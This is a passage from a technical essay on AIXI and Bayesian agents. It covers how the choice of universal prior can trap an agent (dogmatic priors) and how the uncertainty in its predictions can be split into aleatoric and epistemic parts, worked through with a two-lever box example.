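The fourth premise is meant to deal with the choice of language, and a theorem supports it for prediction. If a c-bit interpreter lets machine U run programs written for machine U′, any program for U′ needs at most c extra bits on U. Kolmogorov complexity on U is therefore at most c bits higher, and the bound on mistakes rises by at most c. Since c doesn't depend on the sequence, it eventually becomes negligible, but it may matter over a short life. If the interpreter has 10,000 bits and the predictor will make only 5,000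 predictions, the theorem guarantees nothing useful.

The fourth premise is much weaker for agents. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) note that no such theorem is known for AIXI, and conclude from their counterexamples that there can't be one in general. A predictor finds out when it was wrong because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, but an agent's prior influences its actions, which determine what evidence it receives.

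### A prior that keeps the agent on one path

The box with two levers shows how this can go wrong if the agent also considers a third hypothesis, that once it pulls lever B, neither lever will ever give a reward again. This hypothesis has a weight of 0.3, and the two original settings share the rest equally. The trap then has a 0.7 chance of being absent, and in that case even an agent that knew B's setting would average only 0.7 per pull, so pulling B is worth at most 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Lever A is worth 0.5, so the agent pulls A. All three hypotheses make the same predictions about A, so the weight of the trap stays at 0.3 forever and the agent never tries B.

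Leike and Hutter prove that a universal prior can do this for any computable policy π. They begin with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and construct an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, ν pays zero reward forever, which they call hell. An algorithm can generate ν because it needs only ξ and π, so ν was already on the list. The new mixture simply gives it far more weight:

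ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. This is still a universal prior, since every environment on the list keeps a positive weight.

ν and ξ give the same probability to everything the agent sees while it follows π, so their posterior weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.01, these are about 0.99 and 0.0099. Departing from π brings no reward under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected reward is at most about 0.0099. The agent therefore follows π whenever it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from doing so.

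This is called a dogmatic prior. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, an agent with a dogmatic prior might stick to a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, even though random guessing would get half. The threat of hell affects only an agent that values future rewards, so AIXI succeeds at this task if it considers only the next reward.

A different construction removes all preference between actions. For an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps, Leike and Hutter build a machine that uses the first m bits of each program to scramble the agent's actions. Every sequence of actions gives the same distribution of percepts when averaged over all possible scramblings, so every policy is Bayes-optimal. The machine is contrived, as they admit, because it has no program of m bits or fewer. The result also fails if the agent lives longer than m steps.

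These results also affect Legg–Hutter intelligence, a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. It averages an agent's performance over all computable environments, with more weight for simpler ones. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it and the measure use the same machine. With a different machine, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

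### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Pareto optimality is a weaker standard that does not depend on the prior's weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI meets this standard, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy meets it in the class of all computable environments.

Every policy π is Pareto optimal over the class of computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. A policy that did better than π somewhere would have to choose a different action after some history h. But the class also contains an environment that reproduces the percepts in h, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The other policy does worse than π there. A program can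 generate this environment even if π is incomputable, because the program needs to store only one history and one action. Such environments are finite POMDPs, so restricting the class to finite POMDPs would not make Pareto optimality any more informative.

### Replies

It is plausible that dogmatic priors are unnatural and that a sensible designer would not choose one, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the ranking he wanted does not exist. Requiring a short interpreter between the chosen machine and a reference machine leaves the choice of reference machine to be justified, and might not exclude dogmatic priors either. When ε is 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only about seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. In the other direction, the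 number of extra bits depends mainly on the length of the program for π, which is short if π always takes the same action.

The problem is less serious in environments without traps. Leike and Hutter point out that in the class of ergodic MDPs, where no action permanently cuts the agent off from other states, the Bayes-optimal policy becomes optimal if the agent's effective horizon grows without limit.

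Other responses change the agent. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents Are Asymptotically Optimal*, propose an agent that acts on the most favourable hypothesis still compatible with its evidence, instead of averaging over all hypotheses. At the box, this agent would assume that B is set to 0.9 and pull it. Sunehag and Hutter prove that it eventually behaves optimally when the class of environments is finite. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds periods of deliberate exploration to AIXI. Its average shortfall from the optimal value tends to zero in every computable environment, whichever machine is chosen.

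Both agents would pull lever B even if the trap were real. After that, no policy could earn any reward, so anything either agent did would count as optimal. Leike and Hutter doubt that BayesExp meets the right standard, because it has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, use AIXI as a theoretical upper limit on machine intelligence. They acknowledge that it does not get the highest reward in every environment, but say that no agent does better on average under this prior. This is true by AIXI's definition, and a different universal machine would give a different upper limit. They also accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest training an approximate predictor on as much interesting data as possible. That may be good engineering advice, but it makes the agent's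 starting beliefs depend on what data someone chose to collect.

### What an approximation can lose

Any real agent would have to replace the universal mixture with an approximation, such as a trained neural network. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, studies how much an agent can lose when its approximation is good on average over the training data. Let η be the number of bits per episode by which the learned predictor's training loss exceeds that of the ideal mixture. Let κ be the largest ratio between how often the deployed agent and the training policy reach the same situation, with both frequencies measured under the mixture. The total squared prediction error in an environment μ is then at most

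2 ln 2 · (K(μ) + κ · η · 2^K(μ))

The first term is the error that learning ordinarily incurs, and the second is the error that approximation adds. For an environment of complexity 20, with κ = 10 and η = 0.001, the first term in the brackets is 20 and the second is about 10,500. Squared error cannot exceed 2 per step, so an error this large can accumulate only in long episodes.

Suwandi proves that infinitely many computable environments incur a penalty of this order. In the construction, the environment produces a long string with no pattern and then only zeros. The learned predictor agrees with the ideal mixture except after that string, where it predicts fair coin tosses if the agent takes an action that was rare in training. The string is so improbable under the mixture that this mistake barely affects the training loss. An agent deployed in that environment always sees the string, takes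 the rare action, and encounters the error at every step afterward.

The two kinds of rarity do not always multiply, because the rarity of the environment matters only to the extent that the environment can already be identified from the history. If all environments look the same until the last prediction, the penalty depends on κ and η but not on the complexity of μ.

Planning can make a model's errors more harmful because an agent tends to choose actions whose value its model overestimates. In one of Suwandi's examples, the agent makes a series of yes-or-no choices. Every series has a 1/2 chance of a reward except one, which has a 1/4 chance. The model puts that chance at 3/4. With 20 choices, training on random choices reaches that series about once in a million episodes, so the error adds less than a millionth of a bit to the training loss. The planner chooses that series, and its expected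 reward is 1/4 lower than it would be with any other. The theorems assume finite episodes and predictions that sum to one, so they do not directly cover AIXI's semimeasures.

### A distribution over returns

An agent can also learn to act well without a distribution over environments. Kim and Lee propose AIQI, which puts its prior on return-predictors. A return-predictor takes a history and an action and gives a probability for each possible total reward over the next H steps, with totals rounded to a fixed number of levels. The agent averages its return-predictors the way ξ averages environments, and updates their weights as past returns become known. It usually takes the action with the highest expected return, but occasionally picks one at random. It never predicts individual observations or simulates possible futures.

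Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI's value eventually stays within any chosen ε of the optimal value. Deterministic policies such as AIXI cannot achieve this when ε is below 1/4. The guarantee compares AIQI's value with the best value still achievable from the agent's current history, so it does not protect against traps that random exploration may trigger.

The proof also requires a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's class must contain the true distribution of returns under its own policy, which itself depends on the agent's predictions. Adding more environments to a list would not meet this condition, because the agent must have a correct hypothesis about the results of its own future behaviour.

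## Whether the agent's beliefs contain two kinds of uncertainty

Whether AIXI seems able to represent real randomness depends on how one writes its prior. Researchers often write it as a sum over deterministic programs, each of which returns exactly one percept for any history and action. The agent's uncertainty then seems to be entirely epistemic, because the only thing it doesn't know is which program is running. But one can also write the same prior as a mixture of stochastic environments. Part of the uncertainty then seems to be aleatoric, because it would remain even if the agent knew which environment it was in.

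In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) starts with an agent that knows its deterministic environment, then gives it a probability distribution over such environments instead. He allows the distribution to describe an environment that behaves randomly, incomplete knowledge of a deterministic one, or a combination of the two, and the formulas are the same in every case.

A Bayes-optimal policy depends only on the probabilities that the mixture gives to histories, and deterministic and stochastic hypotheses can produce the same probabilities. We therefore cannot infer from the agent's behaviour which part of its uncertainty to label ignorance and which part to label chance. This does not show that the division is entirely absent from the agent, because the mixture's probabilities also determine what the agent expects to learn.

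### How deterministic programs represent chance

A short program can make Solomonoff's machine copy the rest of its input to its output. Adding any 30 bits to this program gives a longer one that prints those 30 bits. These longer programs all have the same length and so the same weight, and among those that have printed the same bits so far, half print 0 next. Each one is deterministic, but together they give the same probabilities as a fair coin. If the agent watches a real coin, each toss eliminates half of the remaining programs, and the rest are again evenly split between 0 and 1 for the next toss.

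The same method works for a lever that pays with probability 0.9. A program can read its remaining input as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1 and print a win if the number is below 0.9. It reads only enough digits to determine which side of 0.9 the number is on, which takes two digits on average. It then uses new digits for the next pull.

Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) prove in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that this regrouping works for the whole prior. Suppose a machine T receives a stream of fair coin tosses as input, and let λ(x) be the probability that its output begins with x. Then λ is a stochastic hypothesis, even though T is deterministic. Every semimeasure that an algorithm can approximate from below is the λ of some machine, apart from a technicality about the empty string.

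In their definition of a universal machine, each working program consists of a code c for some machine, followed by an input for that machine. Solomonoff's prior M is a sum over all these programs. Collecting the programs that begin with the same code gives

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|cᵢ|) · λᵢ(x)

where cᵢ is the code for machine i and λᵢ is that machine's stochastic hypothesis. The sum over deterministic programs has become a mixture of stochastic environments, and the weight of each environment depends on the length of its code.

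The proof in the other direction builds a machine from a mixture. Suppose a hypothesis has a weight of 0.375, which is 1/4 + 1/8. The construction assigns its machine two codes, one with 2 bits and one with 3. A random input begins with one of these codes with probability 0.375, as required. Because the weights of all the hypotheses add up to at most 1, a standard theorem guarantees that there are enough codes for all of them, and that no code is the beginning of another. An algorithm must also be able to approximate the weights from below.

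The two constructions therefore define exactly the same set of priors. Earlier proofs had shown only that a prior of one form is never more than a constant factor larger than a prior of the other. Leike and Hutter use the result to treat the mixture as an equivalent definition of Solomonoff's prior.

The theorem does not cover every prior with the dominance property that guarantees learning. Wood and colleagues construct one that assigns a probability of exactly 1/2 to each value of the first bit. A universal mixture can't do that, because some of its programs stop before printing anything, which leaves a little probability unassigned.

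Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, shows that the random bits need not come from a fair coin. Any other computable source produces the same set of priors, provided that no single infinite sequence has positive probability and one chooses a universal machine to suit the source. An agent could therefore get exactly the same beliefs from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, even though the usual weight of 2^(−length) looks like a principle of indifference between bits.

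### The same exchange when the agent acts

Wood and colleagues consider only prediction. Hutter considers agents and represents a deterministic environment as a function that takes a sequence of actions and returns a sequence of percepts. The probability of a percept sequence given an action sequence is the total weight of the functions that return those percepts for those actions. He states that the agent chooses the same actions whether it plans with the weighted functions or with the resulting probabilities.

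One can picture each function for the box with two levers as a table of payments that someone filled in before the first pull, tossing a coin for each of lever A's entries. All the randomness then occurs before the agent acts, which makes no difference from the agent's point of view.

The weights on the tables are not unique, because the agent can pull only one lever at a time. Suppose each of two levers pays with probability 0.5 on a given step. A single coin toss might determine whether both levers pay or neither does, or it might determine which one pays. The agent never sees what the other lever would have paid, so both arrangements give it the same probabilities and the same best actions.

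If an agent is not Bayes-optimal, its behaviour may depend on how its beliefs are written down. Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent, for example, acts on the most favourable hypothesis that its observations have not ruled out. If its hypotheses are all the possible payment tables instead of the two settings of lever B, some table will always match every past payment and contain a win on every future pull of either lever, so the agent could lose a thousand times on B and still have no reason to switch.

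### Two pulls in a row

There are at least three ways to write down the Bayesian agent's beliefs about lever B. If the hypotheses are the two settings, 0.9 and 0.1, the agent's uncertainty is partly epistemic and partly aleatoric. The mixture ξ is itself an environment, so it can also be the only hypothesis, with a weight of 1. The agent is then certain of its environment, and all its uncertainty is aleatoric. If the hypotheses are payment tables, all its uncertainty is epistemic.

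Every sequence of payments has the same probability under all of these descriptions. For example, the probability of two wins in a row is 0.41 under each of them, compared with 0.25 on lever A, so the levers differ whichever description is used.

Now suppose a mechanism inside the box redraws lever B's setting before each pull, choosing 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. The table compares this lever with the original one.

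| Two payments | Lever A | Lever B, fixed setting | Lever B, redrawn setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win, win | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Win, loss | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Loss, win | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Loss, loss | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

If the box redraws lever B's setting before each pull, lever B is indistinguishable from lever A, however many times the agent pulls it. The agent still doesn't know the setting before each pull. But it can learn from a payment only about a setting that the box is about to replace, so its predictions of payments don't show that it is ignorant of the setting.

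With a fixed setting, a win on lever B raises the probability of another win to 0.82, and the agent then prefers B to A. With a redrawn setting, the agent remains indifferent. An observer could therefore tell the two agents apart by watching what they do after a win, and could infer how much each expects present percepts to help it predict later ones. But the observer couldn't infer from behaviour whether an agent regards the remaining unpredictability as chance or as ignorance of a table.

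### De Finetti's theorem

In some cases the joint predictions determine a unique division. Bruno de Finetti established the best-known case in the 1930s. A sequence of wins and losses is exchangeable if its probability depends only on how many wins and losses it contains, not on their order. De Finetti proved that if an agent considers an infinite sequence of pulls exchangeable, exactly one distribution over a bias p reproduces all its predictions when p is drawn first and each pull then wins independently with probability p.

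The distribution of p is unique because the probability of k wins in a row must equal the average of pᵏ, and these averages for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on determine the whole distribution. For lever B with a fixed setting, the first three averages are 0.5, 0.41 and 0.365. For lever A, they are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If the agent instead thought every bias between 0 and 1 was equally likely, they would be 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The probability of winning the first pull is the same in all three cases, but the probability of winning both of the first two pulls differs.

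The agent's predictions for two pulls are enough to show how uncertain it is about a lever's bias. The probability of two wins minus the square of the probability of a win on a single pull equals the variance of p, which is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16 for lever B and zero for lever A.

The theorem restores the distinction between ignorance (the distribution over p) and chance (the independent pulls) only if we have already assumed that each hypothesis must treat the pulls as independent. The payment tables could still serve as the hypotheses instead, and they give the same predictions. De Finetti believed that probabilities exist only as degrees of belief. For him, the theorem explained why people can talk usefully about an "unknown probability" without supposing that one exists.

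The theorem also requires an infinite sequence. Suppose a box contains one winning and one losing ticket, and the agent draws both. Win–loss and loss–win each have a probability of 1/2, so the order doesn't matter, but two wins and two losses are both impossible. No distribution over p can reproduce this, because any p above zero would make two wins possible, and a p of zero would make two losses certain.

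Order matters in most of the environments a general agent might face. If a door opens only after the agent finds a key, the two events are not exchangeable. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved a version of de Finetti's theorem in 1980 for processes that keep returning to their starting state and in which the probability of a sequence depends only on how often each state follows each other state. The class of all computable environments has no comparable symmetry, so an agent's predictions there do not determine a unique list of hypotheses.

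### A puzzle about five tosses

Solving one puzzle from the philosophical literature on belief revision seems to require distinguishing chance from ignorance. An agent expects to see five tosses of a coin and considers the sequences HTTHT and HHTTH equally probable. The first toss lands heads. The puzzle is whether the agent should now consider one sequence more probable than the other.

One answer is no, because both sequences begin with heads and so the first toss doesn't favour either. The opposing answer is that if the coin is biased in a direction the agent doesn't know, the first toss is evidence of a bias towards heads. HHTTH contains more heads than HTTHT, so it seems that the agent should now consider HHTTH more probable. This argument relies on both an unknown bias and the chance of each toss, so we may suspect that an agent that doesn't distinguish between them would get the answer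 wrong.

Using the biases of lever B, 0.9 and 0.1, we can check. The two sequences do start out equal:

P(HTTHT) = ½ · 0.9² · 0.1³ + ½ · 0.1² · 0.9³ = 0.00405

P(HHTTH) = ½ · 0.9³ · 0.1² + ½ · 0.1³ · 0.9² = 0.00405

After the first head, the heads-biased coin has a weight of 0.9. The remaining four tosses have the probabilities

P(TTHT | H) = 0.9 · (0.9 · 0.1³) + 0.1 · (0.1 · 0.9³) = 0.0081

P(HTTH | H) = 0.9 · (0.9² · 0.1²) + 0.1 · (0.1² · 0.9²) = 0.0081

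HTTH and TTHT are still equally probable, even though HTTH has more heads and the agent is right to believe that the coin probably favours heads. HTTH has two heads and two tails, so it is equally improbable whichever way the coin is biased. TTHT is very improbable if the coin favours heads, but 81 times more probable if it favours tails. This higher probability exactly makes up for the lower weight the agent gives to a tails bias.

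Part of the intuition is still correct. The next toss now lands heads with probability 0.82. Exactly two heads in the next four tosses is also more probable than exactly one (0.0486 compared with 0.0324), but only because two heads can occur in six orders and one head in four.

A shorter argument uses Bayes' rule, which divides the probability of each five-toss sequence by the probability of a head on the first toss, 0.5, so the two equally probable sequences stay equally probable. The result doesn't depend on the particular biases. If the agent had initially given the heads-biased coin a weight of 0.6, HHTTH would have been more probable from the start, and the first head would have left the ratio between the two sequences' probabilities unchanged.

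The agent could do this calculation using only a list of the 32 possible sequences and their probabilities, with no information about coins or biases. The unknown bias is a convenient way to work out the list. Once the agent has the list, it can update correctly without distinguishing chance from ignorance.

### Which data could reduce the uncertainty

Researchers often define epistemic uncertainty differently, as the part of uncertainty that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition can conflict with the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, which is how much knowing the true hypothesis would help with the prediction.

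Young's example has two kinds of input. The correct label for each input of the first kind is a fair coin toss. All inputs of the second kind have the same label, a hidden bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner trains only on inputs of the first kind and then has to label an input of the second kind. Someone who knew the hidden bit would have no uncertainty about that label, so all the learner's uncertainty is epistemic under the usual measure. But no amount of training data of the first kind reduces it, so none of it is epistemic under the other definition, even though a single labelled input of the second kind would remove it.

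Young concludes that uncertainty is reducible only relative to an acquisition class, the set of ways the learner may gather more data. One could reply that epistemic uncertainty is whatever some data, of any kind, could reduce in principle. That definition would agree with the measure again, but a learner's failure to improve with more training data would no longer be evidence that its uncertainty is aleatoric.

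An agent that may only pull lever A is in the same position with respect to lever B's setting. The redrawn lever differs because even unlimited pulls of B don't help. If the box had a window showing the current setting, this would add an observation to the agent's percepts, and the agent could look before each pull and predict the payment with a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 instead of 0.5. Uncertainty that is indistinguishable from chance in a model of payments alone is partly ignorance of the setting when the model also includes settings.

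### Which hypotheses the agent has

A richer set of hypotheses can turn what an agent treated as chance into uncertainty that it could reduce by learning more. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss. Most people treat the result as chance, but someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict it better than chance. The paper concludes that the distinction between chance and lack of knowledge is unambiguous only within a given model. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes the boundary between the two as a decision about where to stop refining the model, not a property of the world.

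*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) accepts this for many practical sources of uncertainty, but not for fundamental physics. It argues that the randomness of radioactive decay comes from physical law, so a wider hypothesis class would not recover determinism. Some physicists disagree. Bohmian mechanics, for example, reproduces the predictions of quantum theory with deterministic laws and initial particle positions that nobody can fully know.

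If decay were random, that would be a fact about the world, but it would not give us a unique way to divide the agent's beliefs into two kinds of uncertainty. Even if decay is random, there is a deterministic hypothesis that lists every decay the agent will ever observe. The list needs about as many bits as the observations it predicts, so a universal prior gives it too little weight for the agent to identify it before the observations arrive. Physical randomness would make the agent's predictions impossible to improve, whether we describe them with random decays or with a list the agent doesn't have.

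A pseudorandom generator illustrates the role of the hypothesis class. It is a deterministic program that turns a short number, the seed, into a long sequence of bits that looks random. Suppose the seed has 20 bits, which allows about a million possible sequences. An agent whose only hypotheses are coins with a fixed bias will conclude that it is watching a fair coin. It will assign each new bit a probability of 1/2 forever and classify all the remaining uncertainty as aleatoric.

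A second agent also considers the generator as a hypothesis. It puts half of its prior weight on a fair coin and spreads the other half evenly over the million seeds. Each new bit halves the probability of the whole sequence under the fair coin, while under the true seed that probability stays at 1. After 20 bits the coin and the true seed have about equal weight, and after 30 bits the seed is about a thousand times more probable. From then on, the agent can predict almost every bit. If the bits had come from a real coin, the chance that any seed still matched after 30 tosses would be only about one in a thousand.

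Uncertainty about the bits is chance to the agent whose hypotheses include only coins, but ignorance to the agent whose hypotheses also include the generator. Nothing in the first agent's beliefs indicates that a better hypothesis exists. AIXI's hypothesis class contains every such generator, so AIXI would start to predict the bits after seeing roughly as many bits as the generator's program and seed contain. If the generator is cryptographically secure and has a 256-bit seed, no computer anyone could build would find the seed in time, so a practical agent would predict the bits no better than an agent that treated them as coin tosses.

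## Measuring the part that could be learned

Before the first pull, the agent's uncertainty about the next payment is 1 bit for either lever. A widely used formula splits this bit into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Many researchers expect more data to remove the epistemic part, which for lever B requires the agent to be able to pull it.

### Splitting the entropy

Write ν for the true hypothesis and y for the next percept. The formula is

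H(y) = Σ w(ν | h) · H(y | ν) + I(ν; y)

The left side is the entropy of the mixture's prediction. The sum is the entropy that would remain, on average, if the agent learned the true hypothesis. The last term is the mutual information between the hypothesis and the percept. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) credits Depeweg and colleagues (2018) with formalizing this decomposition and Smith and Gal (2018) with popularizing it.

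Under both hypotheses, lever A has a 0.5 chance of a win, so its one bit of uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. Lever B also has one bit of uncertainty, but someone who knew the setting would predict a win with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and either prediction has an entropy of 0.469 bits. The other 0.531 bits are epistemic.

After one pull of B, whether it wins or loses, the total falls to 0.680 bits. The aleatoric part is still 0.469, so the epistemic part falls to 0.211. If the second pull has the opposite result, the weights return to 0.5 and the epistemic part returns to 0.531. A single result can therefore raise the epistemic part, although each pull lowers it on average.

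The expected epistemic parts before the first three pulls are 0.531, 0.211 and 0.120 bits. Over unlimited pulls, they add up to exactly 1 bit, the agent's initial uncertainty about the setting. This follows from the chain rule for mutual information, one of the tools Lu and colleagues use to measure learning in bits. In nats, the three figures are 0.37, 0.15 and 0.08, the same as the mixture's expected prediction errors on those pulls.

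These figures assume that the hypotheses are the two settings. If they were payment tables instead, the whole bit of uncertainty would be epistemic for both levers, so we can't use the formula to tell whether the agent's beliefs really contain two kinds of uncertainty.

Researchers who agree on which models are still possible may disagree about how much epistemic uncertainty remains. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner that has ruled out every bias of a coin except 0 and 1, which it considers equally likely. Measured by mutual information, its epistemic uncertainty is 1 bit, the maximum for a coin. But under axioms that Wimmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, epistemic uncertainty shrinks with the set of possible models, so it is close to zero here because only two are left. Under those axioms it would be greatest if every bias were equally likely, a case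 in which the mutual information is only 0.279 bits.

For an agent that has to predict the next toss, mutual information seems the better choice, since the two remaining models predict opposite results. The number of models left is more relevant to how much of the original list the agent has eliminated.

### Two words for seven quantities

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that such disagreements are inevitable because researchers use two words for too many things. They find four different quantities called "aleatoric" and three called "epistemic" in influential work by Yarin Gal and his co-authors from 2016 and 2017.

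The three epistemic quantities are the entropy of the model's parameters, the information the next observation is expected to give about those parameters, and how much unlimited data would reduce the entropy of the model's predictions. For lever B, the first is 1 bit and the second is 0.531 bits. The third is also 0.531 bits if the agent will pull B, but zero if it will only pull A.

The quantities called aleatoric include the entropy of the data itself and the entropy that remains in the model's predictions after unlimited data. These two differ if the model is wrong. Suppose lever B really pays with probability 0.7, which neither hypothesis allows. After many pulls the agent will be almost certain of the 0.9 setting, and its predictions will have an entropy of 0.469 bits, but the payments have an entropy of 0.881 bits.

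### Uncertainty as the cost of the best decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose to start from a decision. The agent must choose an action a, and its loss ℓ(a, y) depends on an outcome y that it doesn't know. Its uncertainty is the loss it expects from its best action:

uncertainty = min over a of E[ℓ(a, y)]

Suppose the agent's action is to name a number a, and the loss is the squared error (a − y)². The expected loss equals the variance of y plus the squared distance between a and the mean of y. The agent can make the second term zero by naming the mean, so its uncertainty is the variance.

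Now suppose the action is to announce a probability for every outcome, and the loss is −log₂ of the probability announced for the outcome that occurs. If the agent believes p and announces q, its expected loss is the entropy of p plus the relative entropy between p and q. The relative entropy is zero only if q = p, so the agent minimizes its expected loss by announcing p, and its uncertainty is the entropy of p. Bickford Smith and colleagues take both derivations from a 1998 report by Philip Dawid.

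The table applies three losses to lever B. In the last row, the agent guesses whether the lever will pay and loses one point if the guess is wrong.

| Loss | Uncertainty now | Expected uncertainty once the setting is known | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, in bits | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Squared error | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Wrong guess | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Learning the setting removes 53% of the uncertainty as measured by the first loss, 64% by the second and 80% by the third. For some decisions it removes none. If someone offers the agent a guaranteed payment of 0.95 instead of one pull of B, the agent should accept no matter which setting is true, so learning the setting would not improve its decision.

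### Defining the reducible part by the data

Bickford Smith and colleagues define the reducible part of an agent's uncertainty as its present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty it would have after unlimited further data. This definition requires a loss, a method of learning from data and a policy for gathering data, but no list of hypotheses. Under log loss, an agent that applies Bayes' rule and keeps pulling B has 0.531 bits of reducible uncertainty, whether we describe its beliefs with settings, payment tables or the mixture alone.

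The reducible part is zero if the agent never pulls B. It is also zero if the agent pulls B but never changes its predictions, because more data then can't improve them.

The definition averages over the data that the world would really produce. The agent doesn't know that data, so in practice it has to predict it with its own model, and the resulting estimate can be poor. One of the paper's test cases is a learner that watches a fair coin without knowing that it is fair. If the learner starts by treating every bias as equally likely, the entropy formula classifies 0.279 bits of its uncertainty about the next toss as epistemic. But because the coin is fair, the learner will still have a full bit of uncertainty after unlimited tosses, so none of it was reducible. The 0.279 figure is correct on average over all the coins the learner considers possible, but not for the coin it has. In the paper's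 experiments, the error shrinks as the learner sees more tosses.

Since nobody has unlimited data, Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating how much a limited number of observations would reduce uncertainty. One pull of B reduces the agent's expected uncertainty about a later pull by 0.320 bits, and two pulls reduce it by 0.411 bits. Such estimates can also help an agent choose its actions.

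### More data or different data

In 2017, Gal and Alex Kendall described epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that enough data can explain away. Young tests this description with the example of a learner whose training data contains no information about the hidden bit the learner has to predict.

We can reproduce the example with the box by supposing that lever B either always pays or never pays, and that the agent has only pulled lever A. Measured by mutual information, the agent's uncertainty about B is 1 bit, all of it epistemic. It stays at 1 bit even after a million pulls of A, but drops to zero after a single pull of B.

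If epistemic uncertainty is the part that more of the usual data would remove, none of the uncertainty here is epistemic, so all of it must be aleatoric. But the formula's aleatoric term is zero, because an agent that knew the hidden bit would have no uncertainty. Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both definitions.

Young also gives a noisy version, in which the label to be predicted matches the hidden bit 90% of the time. This version describes the original box. The epistemic part for lever B is 0.368 nats, or 0.531 bits, and pulling A never changes it. After k pulls of B, its expected value is at most 0.6ᵏ nats, a bound of about 0.006 nats for ten pulls.

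The contradiction is exact only if the usual data contains no pulls of B, but a similar problem arises when such pulls are rare. If each pull has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being B, Young's bounds imply that, on average, at least a quarter of the epistemic part remains after 780 pulls.

For any acquisition class, or set of ways to gather more data, there is a lowest level to which the learner can bring the expected epistemic part. Using one class for more of the usual data and a wider class that also allows other sources, Young divides uncertainty into three parts:

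- Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if the learner knew the true hypothesis.
- Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty is what more of the usual data could remove.
- Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty is what the wider class could remove but the usual data could not.

If the agent's usual data consists of pulls of A and the wider class includes pulls of B, then 0.469 bits of its uncertainty about B are aleatoric and 0.531 bits are mechanism-reducible. If the agent already pulls both levers regularly, the 0.531 bits are sample-reducible instead.

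The three parts add up to the total only if the wider class can remove all of the epistemic part. If someone seals lever B and there is no other way to learn about it, the 0.531 bits don't belong to any of the three parts. They are epistemic by the entropy formula, but no available plan would reduce them.

### What an observation is worth

Young derives an exact expression for how much an observation z lowers the epistemic part of the uncertainty about a later percept y. The chain rule lets us calculate the information that y and z together give about the hypothesis ν in either order:

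I(ν; y) + I(ν; z | y) = I(ν; z) + I(ν; y | z)

Rearranging gives

I(ν; y) − I(ν; y | z) = I(ν; z) − I(ν; z | y)

The left side is the expected drop in the epistemic part. The right side is the information z gives about the hypothesis, minus the information it would still give someone who already knew y. If z is one pull of lever B and y is the next pull, both sides equal 0.531 − 0.211 = 0.320 bits.

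An observation can be very informative about the environment and still be useless for a particular prediction. Suppose the box has a third lever, C, whose setting is independent of B's. The agent learns just as much about C's setting from pulling C whether or not it already knows B's next payment. The two terms on the right are therefore equal, and the pull doesn't help the agent predict B.

The expression can also be negative. Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin and covered it, and a hidden switch is equally likely to be up or down. The agent's two hypotheses are the positions of the switch, and it has to predict the coin. Knowing the switch's position wouldn't help, so the whole bit of uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric. Then a light shows the agent whether the coin and the switch match, counting heads as up. The agent's prediction is still 50:50, but knowing the switch's position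 would now tell it how the coin landed, so the whole bit has become epistemic.

This can't happen on average with the levers, because once the setting is known, one pull gives no information about another. But the light depends on the coin even when the switch's position is known. If each hypothesis specified both the switch and the coin, the bit would have been epistemic from the start and the light would not have changed that.

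Young finds the same effect with two hypotheses about a random curve. The hypotheses agree about the curve from −3 to 3, where all the measurements are, but disagree about how much it varies outside that range. The epistemic part of the uncertainty about the curve's value at 4 rises from 0.0115 nats with two measurements to 0.0145 with 32. Under the learner's own beliefs, more data can't raise the total entropy on average, so the aleatoric part must fall by at least as much as the epistemic part rises. Young therefore goes too far in calling such measurements harmful for the prediction.

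### Reducible in principle

The obvious defence is that "reducible" was always meant to include uncertainty that other kinds of information could reduce, not just more of the same data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, say that additional information can reduce epistemic uncertainty "in principle". Their example is someone who doesn't know whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". This person may be as unsure as someone waiting for a coin to land. They could easily find out from a dictionary, though not from another thousand pages of English.

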